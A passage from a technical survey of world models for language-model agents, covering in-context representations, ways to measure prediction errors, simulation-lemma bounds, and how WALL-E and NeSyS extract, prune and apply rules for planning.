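That shortcut helps only if the model acts on the rule. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the model has to work out the structure itself. They placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed the model a long random walk, a sequence in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. As the walk went on, the model's internal activations came to mirror the grid. They then gave the model examples of a simple rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word.

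The open models mostly failed, and one of their better results was about 40% accuracy on a 4-by-4 grid. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models of 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The models had built a representation of the grid but largely did not use it.

When Lepori and colleagues instead listed each word with its coordinates, both Gemini models they tested reached the top of the scale, and some open models passed 75%. This result favors world alignment, which mostly puts the rule into words. It is also a reason not to rely on pasting a log of raw transitions into the prompt.

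Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that solved examples help models use the information in the walk. They put fruits on the grid and gave the model up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example had its own random walk and arrangement of fruits, so the model could not copy an answer from it. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families.

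To find out why, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's activations which fruits are neighbours. The probe did equally well with and without the examples, so the examples had not improved the model's map. The researchers then erased the map from the activations and compared the damage with the effect of erasing an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map hurt the predictions more with the examples than without them, which is direct evidence that the examples made the model rely on the map more. The map had also moved to a different part of the activations, where later steps could apparently use it more easily.

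Matsutani and colleagues also report gains from such examples on ARC-AGI puzzles, web tasks and the board game Othello, but they probed the activations only in the grid task. They warn that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as ruling out candidates. Their maps are also static, so the study doesn't test whether a model knows what its actions change, which an agent has to know.

Someone building a frozen agent should check that a rule has an effect, most simply by removing it from the context and seeing whether the predictions change. Including worked examples from other environments in which a rule changes a prediction may also help, though these experiments don't establish that it helps with rules about actions. Code is a stronger safeguard, because a program that blocks mining with the wrong pickaxe does so whether or not the model uses the rule.

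### A guide to the choice

| Consideration | Favours training | Favours a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | The developer has the weights and the hardware to train them | The model is available only through its provider |
| Amount of data | The agent can practise cheaply for thousands of episodes | Each attempt is slow, expensive or risky |
| Rate of change | The rules stay the same for a long time | The rules change between tasks or during them |
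| Need for inspection | Test results are enough | Someone has to read, approve or delete individual rules |
| Cost per decision | The agent will make a great many decisions | Decisions are few, or mistakes cost more than extra computation |

The decision depends first on access to the weights, without which the other rows hardly matter, and then on data. Li and colleagues recommend writing code where the rules are fixed and precise, which can go as far as a complete program that replaces the model's predictions. For open-ended environments, they recommend training if there are enough trajectories and prompting if there are not. By the figures in *From Word to World*, a simple text world needs around 20,000 trajectories, which a simulator can easily generate but most laboratories cannot.

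A changing environment favours leaving the model frozen more strongly than the table suggests. A developer can delete an outdated rule in seconds, but a trained model needs new data and another training run. The key-and-hammer results also raise the concern that an agent trained where the rules almost never change may become less likely to try the alternative when they do.

Written rules are also easier to inspect than trained weights, which contain no list of rules to read, but a rule's presence in the prompt doesn't prove that the model follows it. A developer who trains the model also has to test for lost abilities, such as the ten-point drop on MMLU-Redux.

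A trained agent usually needs less compute per decision than a frozen one, because it can act without reading a list of rules or making a separate prediction. This advantage disappears if the trained agent still looks ahead. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, each imagined step takes one call to the policy and one to the world model, so looking three steps ahead adds six calls to each decision. If training takes C units of compute and saves c units per decision, it breaks even after C/c decisions. If the environment's rules change sooner than that, a frozen model takes less compute overall.

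## Measuring where the model's predictions fail

World alignment can only correct known errors, so it begins by testing the model's predictions. The agent acts in the environment while a program records every transition. The frozen model then predicts each outcome from the recorded state and action alone. Comparing the predictions with the record separates the transitions the model predicted correctly from those it did not. WALL-E 2.0 (Zhou et al.) extracts rules from the real trajectories and uses the incorrectly predicted transitions to decide which rules to keep.

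Every prediction in this test starts from a real state, not from the model's own previous prediction, so a mistake at one step can't cause one at the next. That makes errors easier to trace, but the score doesn't measure how well the model predicts several steps ahead.

The model's accuracy also depends on which transitions it is tested on. If 90% of an agent's actions succeed, a model that always predicts success scores 90% but misses every failure. It is better to count false predictions of success and false predictions of failure separately. False predictions of failure are harder to collect, because an agent rarely tries actions it expects to fail.

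Ordinary play may also leave parts of the rules untested. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) warns that a system can memorise the outcomes of typical play without learning the rules. A small neural network trained on 10,000 transitions exactly predicted only 50% of outcomes on a set of cases covering every branch of the rules.

### What the model has to predict

The simplest prediction target is whether an action succeeds or fails, as in WALL-E, but this misses unexpected effects of successful actions. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of turning on a sink that has a cup in it. The action succeeds, and the cup fills with water. A model that predicts success gets full credit even if it also predicts that the cup will stay empty.

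Asking the model for the full next state catches this error. In Wang and colleagues' text games, the model returns a structured list of every object and its properties, so a program can check the cup. But one wrong property makes the whole prediction wrong. The model also loses credit for details it could not have inferred from its input, such as what is inside a closed drawer.

Another option is to ask the model only for what changes. Li and colleagues favour this for web pages, which can be very long although a typical action alters only a few elements. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 human-written game rules, asking for changes instead of full states raised its accuracy from 63.5% to 73.9% where nothing should change, but lowered it from 59.9% to 51.6% where something should. A program also has to apply the predicted change to the old state before the model can predict a further step,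 and any error already in that state carries over unnoticed.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each observation into small facts. For example, "The fridge 1 is open. In the fridge 1, you see an apple 1" becomes (fridge 1, is, open) and (apple 1, in, fridge 1). A model that predicted an open, empty fridge gets the first fact right and misses the second, however the prediction was worded. Comparing facts shows where the error is, but it misses anything the conversion drops, such as the order of events. It also doesn't distinguish a mistake about the environment's rules from an apple nobody could have predicted. The system sends any mismatch to a language model that proposes a new rule, so an unpredictable apple could lead to a useless rule.

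Some details shouldn't have to match. AgentWorldBench, a test introduced in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), requires an exact match for details such as the result of a computation. But the version number of software that was already installed only has to be plausible, and a timestamp only has to be in the right format and within a sensible range.

### Similar text, different decision

Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How To Train Your World Model*, tried comparing observations with two standard measures of text similarity: BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words' meanings. Both scores barely varied between runs in which performance differed drastically.

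Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, show how badly such measures can mislead. They took observations and removed either irrelevant content or the one object that the agent needed for its next action. A useful measure should penalise the second deletion more, but most gave it the higher score:

| Measure (higher means a better prediction) | Irrelevant content removed | Needed object removed |
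|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| BehR | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Of these measures, only BehR (short for Behavior Consistency Reward) catches the missing-product problem mentioned earlier. It compares how likely the agent's next action is after each version of the page:

BehR = −| ℓ(a* | predicted state) − ℓ(a* | real state) |.

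Here a* is the action that came next in the recorded trajectory. A fixed language model, the reference agent, reads each version of the state, and ℓ is the average log-probability it gives to each token, or piece of a word, in that action. The best value is zero. Huang and colleagues take the exponential of this value to get a score between 0 and 1. If the reference agent gives each token of the action a probability of 0.8 after the real page and 0.2 after the predicted one, the score is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The score also falls if the predicted page makes the action more probable than the real page does.

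Using BehR as a training reward also helped, though unevenly. Huang and colleagues took a world model already fine-tuned on WebShop and trained it further with this reward. Its exact-match accuracy went from 79.1% to 79.2%. They then had an agent built on Qwen3-8B plan inside the world model and replayed its actions in WebShop itself. The replayed actions solved 48% of the tasks the agent could solve by acting directly in WebShop, up from 35% before the further training. With GPT-5 as the agent, the share rose only from 73% to 74%.

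The measure checks only a single recorded action, so a predicted page could be wrong about every other product and still score perfectly. The score also depends on which reference agent is used. The GPT-4o judge in the table compared only content. Telling the judge what the agent is trying to do might be a simpler fix, but Huang and colleagues' comparison doesn't test that.

### How errors grow over a plan

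If each prediction is right with probability p and errors are independent, all the predictions in an n-step plan are right with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, all the predictions in a 20-step plan are right about 36% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires 99.5% accuracy per step.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A model that lacks one rule about fridges may fail on every plan that needs a fridge and get all the others right. For a given average accuracy, such clustering leaves more plans fully correct than the formula predicts. An agent can also reduce the effect of errors by observing the real state after each action and replanning, so that only errors within its look-ahead matter.

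Not every error ruins a plan, so it also helps to know how much wrong predictions can distort the estimate of a plan's value. Kearns and Singh proved a limit, called the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They assume that the model has the same states as the real environment and that each of its transition probabilities and expected rewards is within α of the true one. If α is at most of the order of (ε/(N × T × G))², the model's estimate of any policy's value, with later rewards counting for less, is within ε of the true value. N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that matter, and G is the largest total reward possible in T steps.

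Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version that is easier to use. The model and the environment have the same states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, and whatever policy the agent follows,

Σ |P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)| ≤ ε_T,

where P is the true probability of each next state under that policy and P̂ is the model's estimate. The sum over next states is the L1 norm of the difference. If the model has the rewards exactly right, its estimate of a policy's total reward over H steps is off by at most

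H − (2/ε_T) × (1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ᴴ).

If ε_T = 0.1, meaning the model assigns 5% of the probability to the wrong next states, and H = 20, the bound on the error in total reward is 7.2 out of a possible 20. The older method of proof gives 9.5. Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches the new bound. The agent stays in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but the model predicts a 5% chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward. The true total is 20, and the model's estimate is 12.8.

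An agent that picks the plan the model scores highest can lose up to twice the bound, or 14.3, because the model may score that plan too high and the best plan too low.

The lemma's condition is much stricter than 95% accuracy on average, because it has to hold in every state. If a model is right in 95% of states but certain of a wrong outcome in the rest, ε_T is 2 and the bound rises to 19 out of 20, which guarantees almost nothing. A developer therefore needs to know where the errors are, as well as how many, because errors in a few states that the agent keeps returning to can ruin its estimates.

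### How well unaided models predict

The first careful measurement, now mostly of historical interest, came in 2024, when Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 2,954 transitions from text games about everyday science. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the transitions in which something changed. It did better on changes caused directly by the action (up to 77%) than on those the environment then made by itself (up to 50%), such as a cup filling. Many errors involved arithmetic or scientific knowledge, for example about temperature. On five games that were especially hard for GPT-4, human annotators averaged 80% and GPT-4 averaged 49%. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with only 1.5 billion parameters rivalled GPT-4's overall accuracy, but not its accuracy on transitions in which something changed.

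One of the 2024 results bears directly on world alignment. When GPT-4 had to give the full state, rules that a language model had written from the games' code raised its accuracy on the environment's own changes from 24% to 44%, but it still got more than half of those changes wrong.

Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, tested three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on websites and desktop software. Shown the real next observation and a similar-looking one from the same trajectory, the models picked the right one 77% to 86% of the time. When they had to write out a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans agreed with the reference. These scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets 50% on the first test and the second requires planning as well as prediction. The more informative result is that with relevant tutorials in the prompt, 85% to 95% of the plans agreed.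 The models could evidently plan a long procedure but didn't know how the particular software worked. (The scores for procedures are all multiples of five, so the sample was probably small.)

Mei and colleagues built their system, R-WoM, on this finding. It retrieves tutorials, uses them to simulate the result of each candidate action, and ranks the simulated results. On subsets of two benchmarks, it improved on the baselines by up to 23% and 16% in relative terms.

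Newer models still make many errors on harder tests. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks from programming, business software, games, science and dialogue. In each task, the model is given the history and one action, and predicts the environment's response. GPT-6 Astra got 49.6% right, and the next best model, Grok 4.6, got 28.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4%, but it refused 41% of the tasks, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks. It got about 45% of the remaining tasks right.

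Average accuracy across all the models was 43% when the action changed nothing, 27% when it changed only objects it named, and 5% when it also changed other objects. The 5% figure probably exaggerates how hard ordinary side effects are to predict, because nearly all of those tasks are audits of very long histories, and a single wrong value fails the whole answer.

On AgentWorldBench, which gives partial credit, five leading models from earlier in 2026 scored between 55 and 58 out of 100. Their predictions were strongest on format and consistency and weakest on factual accuracy, so wrong predictions often look plausible.

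These results count against the WALL-E papers' claim that a pretrained model already has most of the dynamics right, at least outside familiar games and kitchens. However, the tests are stricter than WALL-E's success-or-failure check, and an imperfect prediction can still be useful. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent succeeded about 57% of the time when it chose actions by majority vote, 61.7% when it scored the results an untrained model predicted for each candidate action, and 70.4% when it scored the true results.

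Better prediction doesn't always explain better performance, either. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeated RWML's training on ALFWorld, but in one version replaced each true outcome with an observation from a different transition. The model's prediction accuracy fell from 46% to 27%, whereas normal training raised it to 57%. Yet its task success rose from 11% to 35%, close to the 37% reached with normal training. Even rewards decided by a coin flip raised task success to 30%. Most of RWML's gain on ALFWorld therefore doesn't seem to depend on learning correct dynamics, despite the earlier result that rewarding format alone achieved little. A similar check for a frozen agent would be to give it rules from the wrong environment and see whether its performance still improves.

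### Matching the error to a remedy

An incorrect set shows which predictions failed but not why. The most direct way to find the cause is to give the model one piece of information and repeat the prediction. If stating a rule corrects the prediction, the model lacked the rule or wasn't using it. If stating the current situation corrects it, the model had lost track of the state.

Saban and colleagues give an example of lost state. One task requires the model to work out a hidden number from a long history and use it in formulas to decide whether to allow a request. GPT-6 Astra got the correct number, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262, applied the formulas correctly, and wrongly denied the request. A program that kept track of the number would have prevented this error, but another rule would not have.

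| Kind of error | How to recognise it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The model doesn't know the fact when asked, and stating it corrects the prediction | Add a rule |
| Known fact left unused | The model gives the fact when asked directly but predicts as if it were false | Tell the model to check the fact, or check it in code |
| Hidden state | Revealing what the agent couldn't see corrects the prediction | Search first and record what the agent finds |
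| Lost track of the state | Restating the current values corrects the prediction | Keep a running record outside the model |
| Missed side effect | The prediction is right about the object acted on and wrong about others | Add rules for the side effects and predict them in a separate step |
| Wrong calculation | The rule and the inputs are right but the number is wrong | Calculate in code |
| Random outcome | The same action in the same state has different results | Estimate the probabilities from repeated trials |
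| Missing decisive detail | The texts are similar but lead the agent to different actions | Score predictions by their effect on the next action |
| Different wording only | The facts match but the texts don't | Change the comparison and leave the model alone |
| Drift over a long plan | Single steps are right but the imagined plan departs from the real one | Look fewer steps ahead and plan again after each action |

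## Extracting rules from experience and choosing which to keep

A model needs a rule when it lacks a fact about its environment or doesn't use a fact it has. WALL-E has a language model draft many rules and keeps the few that correct the frozen model's mistakes. Drafting rules is easier than choosing among them, because a language model will write many rules, some of them false. In Mars, an agent that used all the drafted rules did worse than an agent with no rules.

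Zhou and colleagues name two forerunners from 2023, neither of which built a world model for an agent. Hypotheses-to-Theories had a language model propose rules for numerical and relational reasoning and validate them on training data. Tuning-free Rule Accumulation collected rules from a model's wrong answers to keep it from repeating the mistakes.

DiVE ("Discover, Verify, and Evolve") came closer in July 2024, three months before WALL-E. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Agent Learning through World Dynamics Modeling*, gave GPT-4o ten recordings of people playing Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, and asked what each action requires and causes. Some answers were wrong. Killing a zombie yields nothing, but GPT-4o's proposed rewards included a health point (the player's health happened to rise at the same moment), a piece of wood, and a bone, which doesn't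 exist in the game.

DiVE therefore has a second component, the Verifier, which checks each proposed rule against a sample of relevant recordings. It drops any rule that doesn't hold throughout the sample or that conflicts with an established rule. Removing the Verifier cut the agent's score in Crafter from 35.9% to 9.8%. This score averages success rates over 22 achievements, with extra weight for rare ones. Removing the Verifier made little difference in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks based on a well-known older game, apparently because the rules GPT-4o drafted from its knowledge of that game were already mostly correct.

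DiVE tries to write down all the dynamics an agent needs, while WALL-E relies on the model's prior for most of them and writes down only corrections.

### The learning loop

In each iteration, the agent first attempts some tasks, three at a time in the Minecraft experiments. A program then compares the frozen model's predictions with the recorded outcomes.

A language model then reads the recorded transitions and any existing rules, and proposes new rules. It is prompted to write as many as possible that fit all the transitions. Each rule must give a condition under which an action will fail and state how to check whether the rule applies. The rules must also be general, so they can't name a specific item or tool. The prompt doesn't distinguish the mispredicted transitions from the rest, so many of the proposed rules cover outcomes the frozen model already predicts correctly.

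The next step, refinement, uses a second prompt to have the language model separate rules that fit every transition from those that at least one transition contradicts, and repair the contradicted ones where it can. Zhou and colleagues included this step because early rules are based on little data. WALL-E 2.0 has no separate refinement step. It adds new rules to the old ones and keeps them all until pruning.

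The language model then translates each rule into a Python function, and a program runs the functions on the recorded transitions and prunes the rule set. Ordinary programs handle both the initial comparison and the final pruning, which provides a mechanical check on what the language model writes in between. In Minecraft, the rule set stopped changing after four iterations.

### One rule in words and in code

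One of the rules from Mars reads: "For action 'make', if 'table' is not in 'near_objects', the action will fail". It goes on to tell the checker to look for a table in the list of nearby objects. In slightly shortened form, the function is:

```python
def make_needs_table(state, action, knowledge_graph):
    if action["action_name"] == "make":
        if "table" not in state["near_objects"]:
            return "No table nearby.", False, "Go to a table first."
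    return "No objection.", True, ""
```

The function returns a success flag that corrects the world model's prediction, a feedback message for the agent about what went wrong, and a suggestion for what to try instead.

The function returns True when a table is nearby, but also when the action is one the rule doesn't cover, such as sleeping. Because True is ambiguous, WALL-E counts a failure rule as *active* only when it returns False. Only active rules override the model's prediction.

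A failure rule can correct only a false prediction of success. If the model wrongly predicts that an action will fail, adding more failure rules won't fix the error. The framework allows for rules that predict success, but the prompt doesn't include a request for them and the published sets contain none. This could matter a lot in Mars, where lava is safe in some worlds. A model that predicts lava will kill the agent needs a rule that it won't.

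Translation can also change a rule's meaning. One of WALL-E 2.0's rules for ALFWorld states that heating fails if the object isn't in the appliance. The Python version instead checks whether the agent is at the appliance with the object in its hand. The code is probably more accurate, since the first WALL-E learned for the same simulator that the agent must be holding the object at the microwave. But the code's suggestion is still to put the object in the microwave before heating it, and an agent that follows this suggestion is no longer holding the object. Pruning can't catch this because it tests only the flag, not the suggestion.

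### What the graphs add

WALL-E 2.0 adds two stores of facts that the code rules can use. The *knowledge graph* records what things require. Its nodes are items, and each edge (u, v, ℓ) links two of them with a label such as "require" or "consume". If the agent always fails to make A unless it has x units of B and y units of C, the language model adds the edges (B, A, require x) and (C, A, require y). (The prompt's example draws the edges the other way, from the product to what it needs.) The labels affect planning. Making a wooden sword requires a table, which remains afterwards, while making a table consumes wood, so an agent that wants both has to gather more wood.

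Two of the Mars rules show why the graph is useful. Both predict that making a tool will fail if the agent lacks the materials. One gets the recipe from a language model, which gives the ordinary version, and this is wrong in any world whose designers changed it. The other gets the recipe from the knowledge graph, which is based on what happened in this world. The graph can still be wrong about quantities. If an attempt failed with one piece of wood and another succeeded with four, the true requirement could be two, three or four.

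The scene graph, the agent's record of what it has seen and where, has edges such as "located in". After each observation o_t, the system updates it by

G_t = f_scene(o_t) ∪ G_{t−1},

where f_scene extracts the objects and spatial relations in the observation. Taken literally, the formula only ever adds edges, so a mug the agent had moved would appear in two places. The working system presumably overwrites old locations.

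Rules that use the scene graph can present advice about which action to choose as a prediction of the action's outcome. One ALFWorld rule predicts that a move will fail if the agent is empty-handed and has already searched the destination, and the target object isn't there. It then suggests a place where the object is or one the agent hasn't explored. This is good advice about where to look, but the prediction is wrong because ALFWorld allows the move. Likewise, a Mars rule predicts that placing a table will fail when one is already in view, on the grounds that the agent should reuse it.

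Zhou and colleagues compared action rules, graphs and the combination of the two. In Mars, the average reward was 5.1 with rules alone, 4.4 with graphs alone and 6.7 with both. The corresponding success rates in ALFWorld were 95%, 88% and 98%. Combining them clearly helps in Mars, but the comparison between rules and graphs is less informative because the graphs-only version put its knowledge in the prompt, while the versions with rules enforced theirs in code.

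### Selecting by coverage

A rule *covers* a mispredicted transition if it is active there and corrects the prediction. Let C(r) be the set of mispredicted transitions that rule r covers. WALL-E 2.0 looks for the set of rules R that maximises

| ⋃ C(r) |, subject to |R| ≤ l,

where the union runs over the rules in R and l is the largest number of rules allowed. Because this is a union, two rules that correct the same mistake get credit for it only once. The first WALL-E wrote the problem slightly differently, as maximising

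Σ y_j − λ Σ x_i, subject to y_j ≤ Σ_i a_ij x_i.

Here x_i is 1 if the system keeps rule i, y_j is 1 if it counts mistake j as corrected, and a_ij is 1 if rule i corrects mistake j. The constraint allows y_j to be 1 only if some kept rule corrects mistake j. The penalty λ for each rule is very small, so correcting more mistakes takes priority over keeping fewer rules.

Both versions use a greedy algorithm:

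1. Start with no rules selected.
2. For each remaining rule, count the mistakes it corrects that no selected rule corrects yet. This is its gain.
3. Select the rule with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every mistake is covered, no rule has a positive gain, or the set reaches its limit.

Suppose the model mispredicted eight transitions, numbered 1 to 8, and there are four candidate rules:

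| Rule | Mistakes it corrects | Gain at the start | Gain after R1 | Gain after R1 and R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | selected | selected |
| R2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| R3 | 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 3 | selected |
| R4 | 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm selects R1, then R3, and then stops, because R2 and R4 correct no further mistakes. The *cover rate*, the share of the model's mistakes that the selected rules correct, is 7/8, or 87.5%. No candidate corrects transition 8, so the system would need another rule for it.

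Greedy selection doesn't always find the smallest set. If A corrects {1, 2, 3}, B corrects {4, 5, 6} and C corrects {2, 3, 4, 5}, the algorithm picks C first and then still needs A and B, which would have been enough on their own. This hardly matters when there are only a few rules. When the number of rules is tightly limited, greedy selection covers, by a standard result, at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as much as the best set of the same size.

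### Predictions that a rule spoils

Coverage counts only the mistakes that rules correct. It ignores correct predictions that they turn into wrong ones. Suppose the record in the example also contains 92 transitions that the model predicted correctly, and R3 wrongly predicts failure in 10 of them, while R1 and R2 spoil none:

| Rules in use | Cover rate | Correct predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
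| None | 0/8 | 92 |
| R1 | 4/8 | 96 |
| R1 and R3 | 7/8 | 89 |
| R1 and R2 | 5/8 | 97 |

By coverage, R1 and R3 are the best pair. By accuracy, the agent would be better off with no rules at all.

The first WALL-E deals with this by discarding any rule that makes even one wrong prediction while active, before it computes coverage. This would remove R3, and greedy selection would take R1 and then R2. The cover rate would fall to 5/8, while accuracy would rise to 97%. Ignoring spoiled predictions then does no harm on the recorded transitions, because no remaining rule spoils any of them.

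WALL-E 2.0 probably keeps the step, though this is less clear. The paper's description of pruning and its algorithm both omit the step, but an appendix repeats the first version's statement that the system removes a rule that is active and wrong. In their conference slides, Zhou and colleagues also describe the final stage as "verification + maximum coverage". The rule about visiting searched places raises some doubt, since an agent exploring a kitchen would surely have returned to a searched place at some point, and the simulator would have allowed it. Either the record happened to contain no such visit, or the check was looser than described.

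### Rules that pass by luck

Discarding rules after one mistake removes a false rule only if the record contains a case that the rule gets wrong. WALL-E prompts for as many rules as possible and checks them against the same experience they were drawn from, so some false rules will pass by coincidence. Suppose an action succeeded four times, and each state includes 50 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each true half the time. The chance that a given feature was false in all four successes is 1/16, so this will happen for about three of the 50 features. Each of those could support a false rule that the action fails whenever the feature is true.

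One published rule, that placing a sapling fails if the agent is facing a table, looks like a coincidence of this kind. It is probably true, but it describes only one failed attempt. The general requirement in Crafter, on which Mars is based, is that a sapling has to go on grass.

An agent rarely tries actions it expects to fail, so a rule that wrongly predicts failure can also prevent the experience that would refute it. Once such a rule has passed its first few tests, the agent may never test it again unless it does so deliberately, or runs out of replanning attempts and takes the action anyway.

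The reported cover rates are better evidence that the rules generalize than the selection process is, because Zhou and colleagues measured them on trajectories from test tasks. In Minecraft, the rules corrected 87% of the mistaken predictions about crafting, 96% about mining, 91% about fighting and 100% about gathering. In Mars, the cover rate rose from zero to 92.3% over five learning episodes. Rules that merely described accidents in the training tasks would not have done so well. But the cover rates don't count correct predictions that the rules made wrong, so they don't establish how accurate the whole world model became.

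Gathering, for example, has a perfect score, but its only rule in the final Minecraft set is the one mentioned earlier, which predicts failure whenever the light is below its maximum. This rule corrects every mistaken prediction of success at night, but it also wrongly predicts failure for every attempt that succeeds at night.

### Chance events

That rule probably survived a check that discards rules after one mistake because the sample was small. If a failure rule is wrong in a fraction q of the cases where it is active, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If gathering at night works 20% of the time, for example, a rule that says it fails passes five tests with probability 33% and 20 tests with probability about 1%.

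If the rule passes, the world model treats a likely failure as certain. If the rule is rejected, the frozen model goes back to predicting success, even though the rule was right four times out of five. An agent with an estimate of the probability of failure could decide when to take the risk, for example when it needs wood urgently and is in good health.

### What happened without pruning

Zhou and colleagues tested the pruning stage in Mars by limiting how many rules it could keep, and then by leaving it out. With no limit, six rules remained after pruning. The table also includes two agents without rules, taken from a separate comparison in the same paper. The score is again an average of success rates that gives extra weight to rare achievements.

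| Setting | Reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No world model and no rules | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Uncorrected world model | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Rules without pruning | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| One rule | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| Three rules | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| Five rules | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| All six selected rules | 6.7 | 15.3 |

The single best rule doubled the score, and each increase in the limit on the number of rules helped, although the gain from five rules to six is small enough to be chance. Without pruning, the reward fell to 1.5, less than half the plain agent's.

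Zhou and colleagues blame noisy or conflicting rules, which is plausible because any one active failure rule is enough to override a prediction of success. If each rule independently blocks 2% of good actions, six rules together block about 11% and 40 rules block about 55%. An agent with 40 such rules spends most of its effort looking for alternatives to actions that would have worked.

The experiment removed the whole pruning stage at once, so it doesn't show which part of pruning helped. The damage from skipping it must have come from false rules, because a rule that is always right and duplicates another changes no predictions, and removing it only shortens the list. Discarding rules that mispredict removes false rules directly, whereas selecting for coverage removes only the false rules that correct nothing new. My guess is that discarding matters more, which fits the large effect of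 DiVE's Verifier in Crafter, but an experiment that switched off each part separately would settle it.

### Counting the damage as well

NeSyS, a later system that shares two authors with WALL-E, replaces coverage with a test that counts both the predictions a rule corrects and those it makes wrong (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*). It keeps a rule only if the rule improves the whole system's accuracy on a development set. In the earlier example, adding R3 to R1 would lower accuracy from 96% to 89%, so R3 would fail the test even though it corrects three mistakes.

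NeSyS begins with the frozen model's mistakes on the development set and groups similar ones together. GPT-5-mini writes a Python rule for each group and gets up to three chances to revise a rule that fails the test. Each finished rule scores the possible outcomes of an action, usually between −1 and 1, and returns zero where it doesn't apply. For outcome i, the system combines the model's probability p_i with the rules' scores e_ij and weights w_j:

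p̃_i = p_i × exp(γ × Σ_j w_j e_ij).

It then predicts the outcome with the highest p̃. The factor γ is 1 plus the difference between the largest and smallest log p among the candidates.

Suppose the model gives a wrong outcome a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3, so that γ is about 1.69. A rule with a weight of 1 that scores the wrong outcome −1 reduces its value from 0.6 to 0.11, so the right outcome is chosen. With a weight of 0.3, the rule reduces the value only to 0.36, and the wrong outcome is still chosen. A rule that is usually right can therefore influence the choice without always overriding the model, which suits chance events better than WALL-E's flag does.

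With the model still frozen, NeSyS raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 32.3% to 48.8% on multiple-choice questions about ScienceWorld, while Zhao and colleagues' version of WALL-E reached 38.3%. On WebShop, NeSyS raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 28.9% to 74.4%, while the same version of WALL-E reached 30.3%. But that version put its rules in the prompt as text, which small models often fail to follow, rather than letting code override the prediction. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence against prompting small models with rules.

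NeSyS can still accept a rule by luck, because it drafts rules from mistakes on the development set and uses the same set to decide which to accept. But Zhao and colleagues freeze the rules and weights before testing once on unseen questions, so luck in the selection doesn't inflate the results above.

They also found that rules can stop being useful when the model improves. After fine-tuning the model in a second phase, they discard any rule that now lowers its accuracy, then look for rules that correct its remaining mistakes. The same should apply when a developer replaces a frozen model with a newer one. A rule about the environment stays true, but the new model may not need it. A rule of thumb that helped the old model may cause errors that the new one would not otherwise make.

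## Planning with the corrected predictions, and what WALL-E achieved

Better predictions help an agent only if it consults them before it acts. WALL-E consults its predictions through a version of *model-predictive control*, a planning method long used in industry. It outperformed the agents it was compared with in Minecraft and solved nearly all of ALFWorld's test tasks. In Mars it had the highest average reward of the language-model agents, but most of its lead came from one world.

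### From searching over plans to checking one action

In its classical form, model-predictive control compares many sequences of actions inside a world model before taking any of them. Zhou and colleagues write the objective as choosing the actions a_t, …, a_{t+H} that maximise

E[ Σ γⁱ × F(ŝ_{t+i+1}) ],

where the sum runs from i = 0 to H. Here ŝ is a state that the world model predicts, F is the reward for reaching it, and H sets how far ahead the controller looks. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a smaller value makes later rewards count for less. The controller carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes what really happened, and plans again from there.

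The search takes a lot of computation because Crafter, the game on which Mars is based, offers 17 actions at every step, which makes about 1.4 million different sequences of five. Classical controllers often sample sequences at random, but most random sequences achieve nothing in a game like this. WALL-E instead has a language model propose actions, relying on the model's prior to make them sensible.

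The agent proposes an action, a separate call to the frozen model predicts the outcome, and the code rules check that prediction. If an active rule contradicts the model's prediction, the rule's prediction replaces it, and the agent receives the rule's feedback and suggestion. The agent revises its proposal and the check runs again, until a proposal passes or the agent reaches the revision limit. At the limit, the agent carries out its last proposal even though it failed the check.

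This loop uses little of the classical method. In the 2025 Mars and ALFWorld experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the agent looked only one action ahead. (An action can be a command such as "mine one stone", which may take several moves in the game.) The researchers describe the agent as moving toward preferred states, but the published algorithm never computes F or compares two workable actions. It accepts the first proposed action that is predicted to succeed. An agent could therefore pass every check by repeatedly proposing to walk two steps to the right, without ever making a tool.

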